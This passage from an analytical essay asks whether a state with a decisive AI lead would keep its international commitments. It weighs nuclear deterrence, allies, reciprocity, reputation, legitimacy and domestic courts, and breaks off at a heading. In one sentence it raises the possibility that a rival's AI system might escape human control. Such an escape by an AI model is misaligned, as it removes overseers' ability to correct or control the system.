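A state's rivals may also be able to punish it with nuclear weapons. Unlike the dead gunslinger in Fearon's example, a state with a secure second-strike capability can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. In an interview Luisa Rodriguez recorded for 80,000 Hours in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argued that AI would not allow one state to dominate the world while its nuclear-armed rivals kept this capability.

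To remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to provide either.

A disarming strike would require destroying silos and bombers, as well as finding submarines at sea and missile launchers that move by road. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might make the ocean "transparent" and pinpoint mobile launchers. But *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that an attacker would have to find and track every submarine and launcher fast enough to act on the information. Even a small chance that one weapon survived could deter the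 attack.

Suppose a rival has 50 submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 61 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each. The chances might not be independent, since one breakthrough in sensors could reveal every submarine and one software fault could spoil the whole attack. Fearon adds that the attacker could not test such an operation realistically, so its leaders could not be sure of their estimate.

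With a cyberattack on the rival's command system, the attacker wouldn't have to find each weapon. Fearon thinks states could guard against this by better isolating their command systems from outside networks. The damage would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

A near-perfect missile defence would have to stop hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably, and distinguish real warheads from decoys. The rival could also avoid missiles by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because of American missile defences. Fearon mentions a suggestion that states could move missile submarines into large inland lakes if AI made them easy to detect at sea.

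These countermeasures take time. The US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expected to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). If AI greatly sped up military research, an attacker might find new weaknesses in a rival's submarines faster than the rival could replace them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could undermine nuclear deterrence in this way. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that nuclear weapons only give a state time to strengthen its deterrent, and that a state without comparable AI could not do this fast enough.

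Fearon's argument is convincing for a state that gains a lead suddenly and has to attack with roughly the forces it already has. It is weaker for a state that stays far ahead for 10 or 20 years and can build sensors and interceptors on an enormous scale. Fearon replies that economic size already counts for little against nuclear weapons, since the United States cannot safely invade North Korea despite having a far larger economy. But an invasion is unsafe because the United States cannot reliably destroy North Korea's weapons, and a long AI lead might change that.

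Leaders may also misjudge their own capabilities. Mitre and colleagues, who edited the collection containing Fearon's chapter, stress that deterrence depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thought it could disarm its rivals might break its commitments as readily as one that could.

Even a secure second strike would protect only some commitments. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable when a state's survival is at risk, but no government is likely to start a nuclear war because another exceeded a cap on computing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could use cyberweapons or advanced drones to overpower others while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed victim could still respond by raising the risk of escalation, especially if it cared more about the dispute than the leading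 state did. That threat might deter an attack that destroyed the victim's power grid, but probably not a series of smaller breaches.

Disarming every rival would not guarantee obedience. Weisiger (2025) observes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with non-nuclear opponents. The United States had ample military power but could not impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan or Iraq. He thinks even a state with a reliable nuclear monopoly might fail to get its way in ordinary disputes. The leading state might therefore still want other governments to cooperate willingly, even if none of them could threaten it.

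### What allies supply

Allies provide some things that better AI would not directly replace, such as territory in useful places. The United States operates from bases in Japan that would matter in a war over Taiwan, and it relies on radar stations in Greenland and Britain for early warning of missile attacks. Better satellites and long-range drones could reduce its need for such sites, but it would first have to build those satellites and drones.

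Allies also help keep technology away from rivals. The United States alone could not stop China from buying advanced chipmaking machines, because Dutch and Japanese companies made many of them. Its controls became much more effective after the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own in 2023. The leading state in Forethought's argument would need similar help to stop others from copying its technology.

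The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so together they could outgrow everyone else without waiting for the American share to rise. But the allies might worry about being left behind later themselves. Forethought illustrates this with 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. The allies would therefore want strong assurances before joining, and the leading state would have a reason to keep its promises to them for as long as it needed their help.

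That reason might not apply to promises the leading state had made to its rivals. Allies that also feared China might quietly welcome a breach that weakened it. They would be more likely to object if the broken treaty protected them too.

### Three cases of dependence

How much pressure other states could put on the leading state depends on how far its AI lead has reduced its dependence on them.

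Under continued dependence, the leading state has much better AI but still needs foreign chips, materials and bases, and its rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Both the United States and China face these constraints in 2026. The constraints would probably last through any lead of a few months or even a few years, because factories, mines and power stations take that long to build. Other states could still punish a serious breach if they were willing to accept the harm to themselves.

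Under economic independence, the leading state can make or replace everything it needs but cannot stop a nuclear second strike. To reach this position, it would probably need rapid growth, a long lead and a sustained effort to keep its technology from spreading. Other states could no longer enforce most treaties by withdrawing trade or military cooperation. Nuclear-armed states could still deter attacks that threatened their own survival, and perhaps that of allies they were willing to defend. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those without a nuclear-armed protector would be exposed.

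Under full independence, the leading state can also disarm every other nuclear power or block its retaliation, and so has a decisive AI lead over all other states. It might reach this point before it could make all its own chips, because once it no longer feared retaliation, it could force others to supply them. Nobody has shown that AI can defeat a well-protected second strike, but the countermeasures that protect second-strike forces have never had to keep up with a rival whose AI was many years ahead. If they failed, L would be close to zero even for an attack on another great power.

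## Reciprocity and reputation when other states have less to withhold

An AI lead would weaken some commitments much sooner than others, because states respond to different breaches in different ways. If a government jails a foreign diplomat, the diplomat's country can jail one of that government's diplomats in return, but other countries have no equivalent response to a government torturing its own citizens. The table sorts legal commitments by what makes states keep them, with estimates of whether that pressure would survive under continued dependence, economic independence and full independence.

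| Commitment | Who could respond to a breach, and how | Continued dependence | Economic independence | Full independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination rules, such as those for air traffic and radio spectrum | Nobody has to, because a state that ignores the rule risks collisions and interference itself | Survives | Survives | Survives, but the leading state can choose the rule |
| Exchanges the leading state still values, such as diplomatic immunity and humane treatment of prisoners | The other party, by mistreating the leading state's own diplomats or soldiers | Survives | Survives while it has people within reach | Weak, because it could threaten far worse in return |
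| Market access | Trading partners, with tariffs and export controls | Survives | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Limits on arms and AI | Rivals, by exceeding the limits too | Survives if rivals can keep pace | Survives for nuclear arms, weak for AI | Mostly gone |
| Duties to people and weak states, such as human rights and non-intervention | Rarely the victims; sometimes other states, with sanctions or protests | Weak | Very weak | Gone |

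The leading state would want to keep most coordination rules, but it might insist on different ones. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner argued that states often agree that they need a common rule, for radio frequencies for example, but disagree about which one, and that powerful states tend to get the one they prefer. Suppose a treaty's plan for dividing the radio spectrum is worth 6 to the leading state and 10 to the other states, and another plan would reverse those numbers. If the two sides use different plans, each gets only 1. A leading state that could hold out longer might switch plans, and the others would follow because 6 is better than 1.

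### Reciprocity between enemies

War is a hard test of reciprocity because enemies have usually stopped trading already and have few other penalties left. The political scientist James Morrow argued in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) that treaties can still restrain enemies if each side expects the other to answer violations with its own. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) gives his fuller results, which cover the wars of the twentieth century. His team rated how each side treated each enemy on issues such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons, based on how serious and frequent its violations were. Of the 947 ratings based on historical evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance and 21 per cent low compliance. In the other 6 per cent, the state practically ignored the rule.

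Enemies tended to behave alike. The two sides were no more than one level apart on this four-level scale in over 90 per cent of cases, compared with about three-quarters if ratings were paired at random. They matched exactly in 54 per cent of cases, compared with roughly a third by chance. Morrow estimated that reciprocity was between 28 and 162 per cent stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty than when one or neither had. He also estimated a five-in-six chance that a side would commit its own first violation within five days of the enemy's, though he could not tell whether that side meant to retaliate.

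The law of war once relied heavily on reciprocity. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) describes rules that bound a state only towards enemies that had accepted them, and that the state could suspend if an enemy broke them.

*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's 2014 book, reports that about 4 per cent of Western prisoners died in German camps in the Second World War, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. But Nazi racial ideology must account for much of the difference. Germany also captured millions of Soviet soldiers in 1941, when the Soviet Union held few Germans and so had little to retaliate with.

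A leading state's enemies would often be less able to retaliate. Morrow found that stronger states violated the laws of war somewhat more than weaker ones, but that the difference largely disappeared when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. This suggests that a state does not abandon its obligations merely because it is stronger. But he was comparing states moderately above and below the average in relative power, and in a war between such states even the weaker side can usually retaliate, because it can take prisoners or shell a town.

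His extreme cases are less encouraging. North Korea could not retaliate when American and allied aircraft bombed its cities in the Korean War, and no treaty on aerial bombing applied. A side that kept to a rule while the other ignored it usually had little means of retaliating. Morrow found only seven cases in which a side chose to keep treating enemy wounded humanely despite the other side's frequent major violations. He also predicted that when the first violation comes late in a war, the winning side is more likely to commit it, partly because it can shield itself from retaliation. Chilton reports that the 2014 book supports this prediction.

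We cannot use these cases to estimate how often a much stronger state spares an enemy that cannot respond, because Morrow chose them for their unusually bad conduct. Some restraint also came from within states. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied more, even when the enemy had not ratified it, whereas ratification made little difference to other states' conduct unless the enemy had ratified too. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, in part because they carried out most of the century's big bombing campaigns.

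AI could also weaken reciprocity over prisoners if the leading state fought mainly with machines, because its enemy would then capture few of its soldiers.

### Limits the leading state would rather not have

Reciprocity works only if a state prefers both sides keeping a rule to neither side keeping it. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, points out that a state may break a law of war that puts it at a disadvantage, even if it expects the enemy to break it too. A limit on AI could become such a rule long before the leading state was economically independent. Suppose a treaty caps each party's training runs at 5 units of computing power, and that without the treaty the leading state could use 100 units and its rival 20. The rival could threaten to leave the treaty too, but that would not deter a leading state that expected to win the race.

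A rival's threat to abandon a shared limit on AI would have more force if the leading state also feared what the rival might build. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations. One argument for an international agreement is that no country could contain the harm from a dangerous AI system within its own borders. If a rival's system might escape human control, the leading state would lose something when the rival abandoned the limit too. Under full independence, though, the leading state might prefer to stop the rival's project by force.

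Limits on nuclear weapons would be more durable, because a rival could still respond by building more warheads. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, in February 2023. The United States then stopped sharing data on its forces.

Human rights treaties have never depended much on reciprocity. When one government abuses its citizens, another gains nothing by abusing its own in response. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention generally lets states suspend a treaty after a serious breach, except for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people. Chilton notes that Morrow's theory has difficulty explaining human rights and climate treaties.

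The duty not to intervene in weaker states has a similar problem, since the victim can rarely overthrow the intervening government in return. Other states may object, but they often do little more. After the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, the United Nations General Assembly deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9. President Reagan said the vote hadn't upset his breakfast. A decisive AI lead would remove little outside pressure to keep commitments like these, because little exists now. States that keep them today must often have other reasons, which an AI lead might leave intact.

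### The record of trade and finance treaties

Treaties on trade and finance appear to work best. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies of what treaties achieved and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on human rights, humanitarian law, the environment, security and maritime affairs mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that seemed likely to improve the others.

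The study measured whether treaties achieved their aims, not whether states complied, and a state can comply with a treaty that changes nothing. Trade is also easier to measure than torture, and governments may sign trade treaties when they already plan to trade more. But we would expect this pattern if treaties work best when states can withdraw something valuable from a partner that breaks them.

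Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments that had accepted the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) obligation not to restrict current payments complied largely to protect their reputations with investors. They were more likely to comply if other countries in their region did, and pressure from markets mattered more than pressure from the IMF.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reached her much smaller estimate with a statistical model that treated the decision to sign and later behavior together, to allow for unmeasured traits that might affect both. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that are likely to comply and still influence what they do. They questioned the assumptions behind von Stein's model and said that selection explained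 little of the gap between her estimate and the original one. When they compared governments that had signed with similar ones that had not, they found effects close to those Simmons had first reported.

Neither von Stein's nor Simmons's explanation of why governments complied is very reassuring about a leading state. Von Stein argues that the duty suited them, and a large AI lead might change what suits a government. Simmons argues that they needed investors. The United States still needs them, since foreigners hold roughly $9 trillion of its government debt, but a state whose economy was growing rapidly might be able to finance itself.

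A dominant state has broken monetary rules before. In August 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold at the fixed price, contrary to its obligations to the IMF. Other members could not make it resume, and they later amended the rules to let currencies float. The United States acted partly out of weakness, because it did not have enough gold to cover the dollars foreigners held, but the other members still needed the dollar too much to exclude it.

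The treaties with the best record may therefore depend on exchanges that an AI lead would make less necessary. However, Hoffman and colleagues also found evidence that effective treaties work more through socialisation, in which governments come to accept a standard as normal, than through long legal processes. If so, trade treaties might remain partly effective even after the leading state no longer needs trade.

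### One reputation or several

Reciprocity and trade penalties come from the states affected by a breach, but the leading state could also lose agreements with other states if the breach damages its reputation. Guzman's general account relies on this reputational effect. He accepts that a breach in one field may be weaker evidence of a state's reliability in another, but he expects at least some of the damage to spread.

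In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), George Downs and Michael Jones argued that a breach usually does much narrower damage, because a state has separate reputations in separate fields. On their account, other governments have reason to distrust it only over agreements that become burdensome for similar reasons to the one it broke, and that it values no more highly. A government that restricts imports during a recession, for example, may still be a reliable military ally.

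Morrow's data provide some support for both accounts. States that violated one of the laws of war more than expected also tended to violate others. Of the 28 correlations between issues, 15 were positive and statistically significant, and none was significantly negative. But the correlations were strongest within two groups of issues. The first was bombing, chemical and biological weapons, and conduct at sea, which commanders largely control. The second was the treatment of civilians, prisoners and the wounded, whom any soldier can harm. This fits Downs and Jones's view that a breach helps to predict others mainly where the causes are similar. Morrow also found little sign that states retaliated on one issue for violations on another, so a state could abandon one rule without necessarily losing the benefit of the rest.

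The disagreement over how widely a breach damages a state's reputation matters for an ordinary state. Suppose the state makes 20 agreements a year, a bad reputation would reduce the value of each by 0.5, and it values each year's benefits at 0.8 of the previous year's. If a breach damaged its reputation for all 20, it would lose 10 a year from next year, equivalent to 40 today, so it would keep a treaty that it could gain 10 by breaking. If the breach affected only the four agreements in the same field, the loss would be equivalent to 8, and the state would break the treaty. But a leading state that needed only four agreements a year would lose 8 even if the breach affected all of them, so it would break the treaty in either case.

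Downs and Jones's argument also implies that if a leading state broke an AI treaty because it no longer needed other states, other governments should distrust most of its other commitments, since the same reason would apply to them. But they might already have inferred from the size of its lead that these commitments were unreliable, in which case the breach would reduce their trust only a little further.

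A reputation for keeping commitments would be most useful to the leading state before its lead was secure, when it still needed suppliers and wanted to avoid a preventive war. But its leaders might not know when they had become safe. Suppose they would gain 10 from a breach but lose 40 if they still needed other states. If they were 70 per cent sure they no longer needed them, the expected loss would be 12, which is more than the gain, so they would comply. If they were 80 per cent sure, the expected loss would fall to 8 and they would breach.

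A state that expected its rivals to catch up would also have some reason to protect its reputation. That reason would be weaker if the lead seemed likely to last for decades, or if leaders thought a later government could disown what they had done.

Even a state with a secure lead might want willing partners. It could force a weaker country to hand over minerals or land for a base, but it would have more trouble forcing foreign scientists to share their best ideas, or companies to build factories that take decades to pay for themselves. The scientists and companies would do these things only if they trusted the leading state not to seize the results. That state would then have reason to keep its promises to them, but not necessarily to a rival it had left behind.

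## Legitimacy as a way to save the cost of force

Even a state that could force others to obey would usually prefer that they obeyed willingly, because force is expensive. A government that thinks the leading state's power is rightful will do much of what that state wants without threats, payments or inspectors. If the government thinks so partly because the leading state keeps its commitments, breaking them would make dominance more expensive to maintain.

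### How willing obedience saves money

Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, argues that people obey a rule because they fear punishment, because it serves their interests, or because they believe it is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. A power that relies on fear has to spend heavily on surveillance and enforcement, and people tend to disobey when nobody is watching. Coercion also breeds resentment, so each use makes people less likely to comply later without being coerced. People who obey out of self-interest keep reassessing whether to obey, and stop obeying when a better option appears. Those who think a rule is legitimate obey it largely from habit. Hurd thinks a power has to spend more at first to build legitimacy than to coerce, but saves on enforcement in the long run.

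The governments that the leading state wants to influence hold these beliefs. The leading state's own officials might also follow a rule because they regard it as their own, but that would restrain them even if legitimacy abroad did not reduce the cost of force.

Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) describes a similar saving in how rulers collect taxes. She called the usual arrangement quasi-voluntary compliance, in which taxpayers "choose to pay" but those who don't are "subject to coercion—if they are caught" (quoted in *Citizen Compliance*). Levi argued that people go on paying only while they trust the ruler to keep its side of the bargain and other taxpayers to pay their share, so a ruler who breaks a promise may need more tax collectors. Krisch's *Imperial International Law* (2004) applies the same idea to states. If weaker states have some influence over a rule, they have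 more reason to follow it, and the dominant state spends less on enforcing it.

Keeping promises may not be enough to make power legitimate. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler 2009) uses African survey data to study how trustworthy government and fair procedures make people feel obliged to obey. But Levi (2019) describes trustworthiness as at best necessary for such beliefs, not sufficient. A leading state could keep every treaty and other countries might still see it as a foreign master, in which case complying would save it less of the cost of force.

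### What a breach costs when force becomes cheap

Suppose the leading state wants other governments to perform 1,000 acts a year, such as closing an unlicensed data center or handing over a suspect. They perform 800 of these willingly, and the leading state enforces the other 200 at a cost of 5 units each, or 1,000 units in total. If it then breaks an important treaty and the number of acts performed willingly falls to 400, it has to enforce 600 at a cost of 3,000 units. The breach therefore costs it an extra 2,000 units a year.

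If AI surveillance and automated force cut the cost of enforcing each act to 0.5, the same breach raises the yearly bill by only 200, from 100 to 300. Other governments care about legitimacy as much as before and withdraw as much obedience, but the leading state can replace that obedience at a tenth of the earlier cost. Even if it lost all willing obedience, it would spend only 500 a year, half of what it spent before enforcement costs fell, when most governments obeyed willingly.

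In the compliance condition, this yearly cost is part of L. With δ at 0.8, losing 2,000 in every later year is equivalent to losing 8,000 today, and losing 200 a year is equivalent to losing 800. A state that could gain 3,000 from the breach would therefore keep the treaty at the old cost of force, when the yearly loss is 2,000, but break it at the new cost, when the loss is 200.

Cheaper force might also tempt the leading state to control much more of what others do. If it wanted 10,000 acts a year instead of 1,000, the breach would again cost 2,000 a year. Constant surveillance might itself reduce willing obedience. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that ruling by threat can undermine people's own commitment to rules. That would matter little in the example with 1,000 acts, where even universal resentment costs at most 500.

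The percentages are invented, and the true ones would be hard to find. Hurd points out that governments may behave the same way whether they are afraid, self-interested or convinced, and that leaders' accounts of their motives are unreliable. Nobody knows how much of the cooperation the United States receives today depends on legitimacy.

### Why dominant states both use and avoid international law

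In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry examined the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. He argued that a victorious state can offer to limit its use of power by joining institutions that bind it too. In return, weaker states accept its leadership, and the order may survive after the victor declines. The United States did this after the Second World War, when it helped found NATO and the IMF.

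David Lake described a similar bargain in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). A dominant state provides security and order, and subordinate states accept its authority as long as it does not abuse it. Lake found that countries more subordinate to the United States spent less on defence and were more likely to join American-led wars. But dependence could also explain this, since a country that hosts American troops can spend less on its own defence whether or not it thinks American authority is rightful. Goodhart (2021) also treats legitimacy as only one reason states support a powerful state.

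These bargains appeal most to a state that expects to need them later. Krisch argues that a dominant state has a strong interest in a stable legal order if it expects to decline, and much less interest if it is still gaining power or wants to remake the system. He also expects dominant states to work harder at legitimacy when two great powers compete, because a government that abandons one usually helps the other. A decisive AI lead could remove both motives, because the leading state might not expect to decline and other governments would have no rival strong enough to turn to.

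A state with a decisive AI lead would still have some use for international law. *International Law in Times of Hegemony* (Krisch 2005) found that dominant states use the law where it helps them and withdraw from it where it constrains them. They also try to make it more hierarchical, or replace it with domestic law that they apply to foreigners. Its examples come mainly from periods of Spanish, British and American dominance. American export controls on AI chips are a recent example of domestic law applied to foreigners, since they cover some goods that foreign companies make abroad but do not bind the US government. A leading state might therefore keep the rules that mainly bound others and abandon those that bound itself.

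That could eventually deprive it of the benefit, because Krisch thinks law can provide legitimacy only if it keeps some distance from power. But he expects short-sighted governments to accept the loss if they think they can use coercion or incentives instead. Cheap automated force would make that choice more attractive and perhaps less short-sighted.

Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that a state no other can stop often fails to get its way because it needs legitimacy to use its power effectively. Only others can grant legitimacy, she argues, which gives them some influence over the state. The state often seeks legitimacy by working through institutions, but then finds their rules and procedures difficult to control.

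Finnemore also thinks such a state can benefit from limited hypocrisy, professing an ideal while sometimes acting against it. If it does this without restraint, it loses legitimacy. So the cost of a breach depends partly on how well the leading state can excuse it. If a plausible legal argument kept willing obedience in the example at 70 per cent instead of 40, the breach would cost only 500 a year, even at the old price of force. Legitimacy may therefore discourage a state from openly repudiating a treaty more than from quietly reinterpreting it.

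### Evidence from occupation and surveillance

A military occupation can need a very large force when the population rejects its authority. In 1995 the RAND analyst James Quinlivan estimated that difficult stabilisation campaigns had needed about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, a country of 25 million people, roughly the population of Iraq in 2003, would need 500,000 soldiers and police. The American-led coalition in Iraq had far fewer and struggled to keep order.

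Force also does not reliably produce a friendly government. David Edelstein, in *Occupational Hazards* (2008), found that most military occupations since 1815 failed to achieve their aims. Occupiers did better when they and the population feared the same outside enemy, as in West Germany and Japan after 1945, and when people believed that the occupiers would eventually leave. Alexander Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke found in 2016 that overthrowing a foreign government seldom improves relations with that country, because the new leaders also have to satisfy their own people.

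Coercion has worked better when the occupier mainly wanted goods and labor. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman argued that ruthless conquerors can profitably exploit modern industrial economies. Nazi Germany, for instance, extracted a large share of occupied France's output with relatively few troops. A leading state that only wanted other countries to supply minerals, or to stay out of AI development, might find force more useful than the United States did when it tried to build a new political system in Iraq.

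Research on policing is more favorable to legitimacy. A review by Tyler (2015) reports that belief in the legitimacy of the police and the law influences compliance at least as much as fear of punishment does. His earlier lecture, *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, calls deterrence costly and minimally effective. But the police catch only a fraction of offenders, and many people who break the law don't expect to be caught. AI surveillance could change that, so these results may understate what deterrence could achieve with it.

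Evidence from China suggests that better surveillance makes rulers rely more on repression. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compared counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times. It found that surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress later unrest. These findings roughly fit the enforcement example, but the Chinese government already had police and officials in every county. A leading state would have to build that presence in foreign countries or do without it.

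### How other countries responded to the United States in 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently tested how much cooperation it can keep while openly rejecting some international institutions. Verfassungsblog's *Structural Rivalry, Hegemonic Contestation, and the Dynamic Resilience of International Law* (2026) argues that American policy has gone beyond the pattern Krisch described, for example by imposing sanctions on the International Criminal Court and on independent experts appointed by the United Nations. Meanwhile, America's main rivals used a 2025 summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation to present themselves as defenders of international law. American conduct amid this rivalry fits poorly with Krisch's expectation that competition between great powers makes a dominant state more careful about legitimacy.

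Foreign opinion of the United States fell quickly. The Pew Research Center surveyed 24 countries in early 2025 and found that favorable views had declined in 15 of them since the previous year. In Canada, they fell from 54 to 34 per cent. Canadians also made about a third fewer return trips by car to the United States in June 2025 than a year earlier.

Governments were slower to stop cooperating. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, as President Trump had demanded. A month later the European Union accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports. Europe's dependence on American markets and military protection explains these concessions better than a belief that the demands were legitimate.

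Coercion had limits. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. Denmark still refused to give up the territory, and he withdrew the threat within days. Governments could also withhold help that was hard to compel. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because British officials thought American strikes on the boats were illegal. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, disputed the report.

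These responses cover less than two years, and trade disputes and fear of abandonment affected them as much as any breach of law. They suggest that a dominant state can lose a lot of goodwill before dependent governments stop obeying its main demands. Before that, it may lose things that those governments and their citizens provide by choice.

### What force buys badly even when it is cheap

Some kinds of cooperation are hard to compel, even with a great deal of force. Hurd notes that coercion works badly for tasks that need creativity or enthusiasm. It is also a poor way to get truthful information, because frightened people may say whatever they think will end the threat. The US Senate's 2014 report on CIA interrogations found that several prisoners subjected to harsh methods had invented information.

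Suppose 100 of the 1,000 acts in the example are of this kind and still cost 5 each to enforce, while the other 900 cost 0.5 each. If willing obedience falls from 80 to 40 per cent for both kinds, the breach costs 380 a year instead of 200, and the 100 difficult acts account for more than half of the 380.

A state with very capable AI might need less of this help. It could intercept messages instead of questioning people, and use AI systems in place of foreign analysts or engineers. The extra cost would shrink or disappear. But people who know they are under surveillance can stop using networks or mislead whoever is listening. If the leading state wanted to stop others from building dangerous AI, it could probably find a huge data center from the air. It would have more trouble discovering that a small laboratory had learned to train a dangerous model on much less hardware, unless someone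 who worked there chose to report it.

Ruling others by force also requires support at home. France had severely weakened the Algerian rebel army by 1960, but the war had become so unpopular that about three-quarters of voters supported Algerian self-determination in a referendum in January 1961. Automated weapons would spare the leading state's soldiers and might make such opposition less likely, but they would not remove moral objections or the fear that a government could use the same weapons on its own citizens.

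The enforcement example supports Patell and Guest's judgement that the cost of ruling as a tyrant is real but probably too small to make a promise of restraint credible on its own. AI, which made domination more rewarding, could also make force cheaper.

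## Internalised norms, officials and courts as limits from inside the state

A government may also keep a commitment because its own officials, judges and voters expect it to. An AI lead over other states does not directly weaken this pressure, because the pressure comes from inside the state. A navy's lawyers, for example, can refuse to approve an unlawful blockade however weak the blockaded country is. In the compliance condition, such resistance is part of D, the loss at home.

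### How a rule becomes part of a state

*How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (Koh, 1999) distinguishes four ways conduct can match a rule. It may match by coincidence, or because people find the rule convenient to follow. People may also follow a rule to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, as when a driver slows down on seeing a police car. Koh calls this compliance, using the word more narrowly than usual. Finally, people may obey a rule because it has become part of their own values, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit on an empty road. Like that driver, a state with a decisive AI lead would have no one outside it to enforce the rules.

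Koh illustrates his sequence of interaction, interpretation and internalisation with the ban on torture. In 1980 a Paraguayan family sued a Paraguayan official in an American court, which ruled that torture violated international law and that the victims of foreign torturers could sue in the United States. Other courts followed, and Congress drew on their rulings when it passed a statute on torture victims in 1992. Koh says that work on the statute helped persuade reluctant officials to accept the UN Convention against Torture. He argues mostly from examples like this one, and acknowledges that the process works only sporadically.

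*Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how a norm spreads among states. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once about a third of states have done so, others follow quickly, partly because their leaders want to belong and to think well of themselves. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Votes for women took more than 80 years to reach 20 countries, in 1930, then reached about 48 more in the next 20 years.

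On that timescale, complying with an AI treaty might have little chance to become a habit before one of the parties gained a decisive lead. Older rules, such as diplomatic immunity, would already be much more firmly established. But states can abandon even established rules, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did when they left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia.

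States may also adopt a norm without being convinced by it. *How to Influence States* (Goodman and Jinks, 2004) calls this acculturation, in which people take on the beliefs and behavior of those around them without weighing the merits or material disadvantages. *International Law and State Socialization* (Goodman and Jinks, 2005) gives an example from British records on the Genocide Convention. British officials thought the treaty unnecessary, but in 1948 their representative warned that voting against it would put Britain in a minority with South Africa and the Slav states. Britain voted for it, largely to avoid embarrassment.

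Acculturation doesn't require the states exerting the pressure to be powerful. Goodman and Jinks note that weak states helped to spread the norm of decolonisation, and that powerful states often adopt human rights norms late. But acculturation works only on people who care about belonging to the group. The leaders of a state that had become much more powerful than any other might no longer regard foreign leaders as their peers.

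### Legal advisers and courts

Government lawyers do much of the everyday work of applying international rules. In November 1992 the US Coast Guard stopped a boat of Haitian refugees ten miles off Florida and planned to send them back to Haiti. American policy was to return Haitians found on the high seas but to hear the cases of those who reached territorial waters. Koh recounts that a senior official then learned of a 1988 Justice Department opinion on the extension of American waters from three miles to 12, and the Coast Guard brought the boat ashore.

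The government gave up little by that decision. Legal advisers had much less influence over the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The British Foreign Office's lawyers thought it would be unlawful without a further Security Council resolution, and their deputy head, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned. The head of the armed forces asked for a clear statement that the war was legal. The attorney general, who had earlier expressed doubts, provided one, and the invasion went ahead.

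Courts can be harder to bypass, and some have applied international law against their own government, as British judges did in the *Zamora* case in 1916. American courts are more reluctant. In 1993 the Supreme Court allowed the return of Haitians from the high seas, although the United States had promised in a treaty not to send refugees back to their persecutors. In 2008 it accepted that a judgment of the International Court of Justice obliged the United States to review the cases of Mexicans on death row, but held that American courts could not enforce the judgment without a statute. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August.

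It may therefore matter whether officials take pride in keeping international law or only domestic law. Koh thinks that repeated compliance can help a state see itself as law-abiding, but Sadat, in *The International Criminal Court and Universal International Jurisdiction*, argues that resistance to international law is deeply rooted in American constitutional culture. Many American officials might risk their careers to defend the Constitution but not a treaty. Congress could better protect an AI commitment by also writing it into a criminal statute, because officials who broke it could then be prosecuted at home.

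### Would voters punish a breach?

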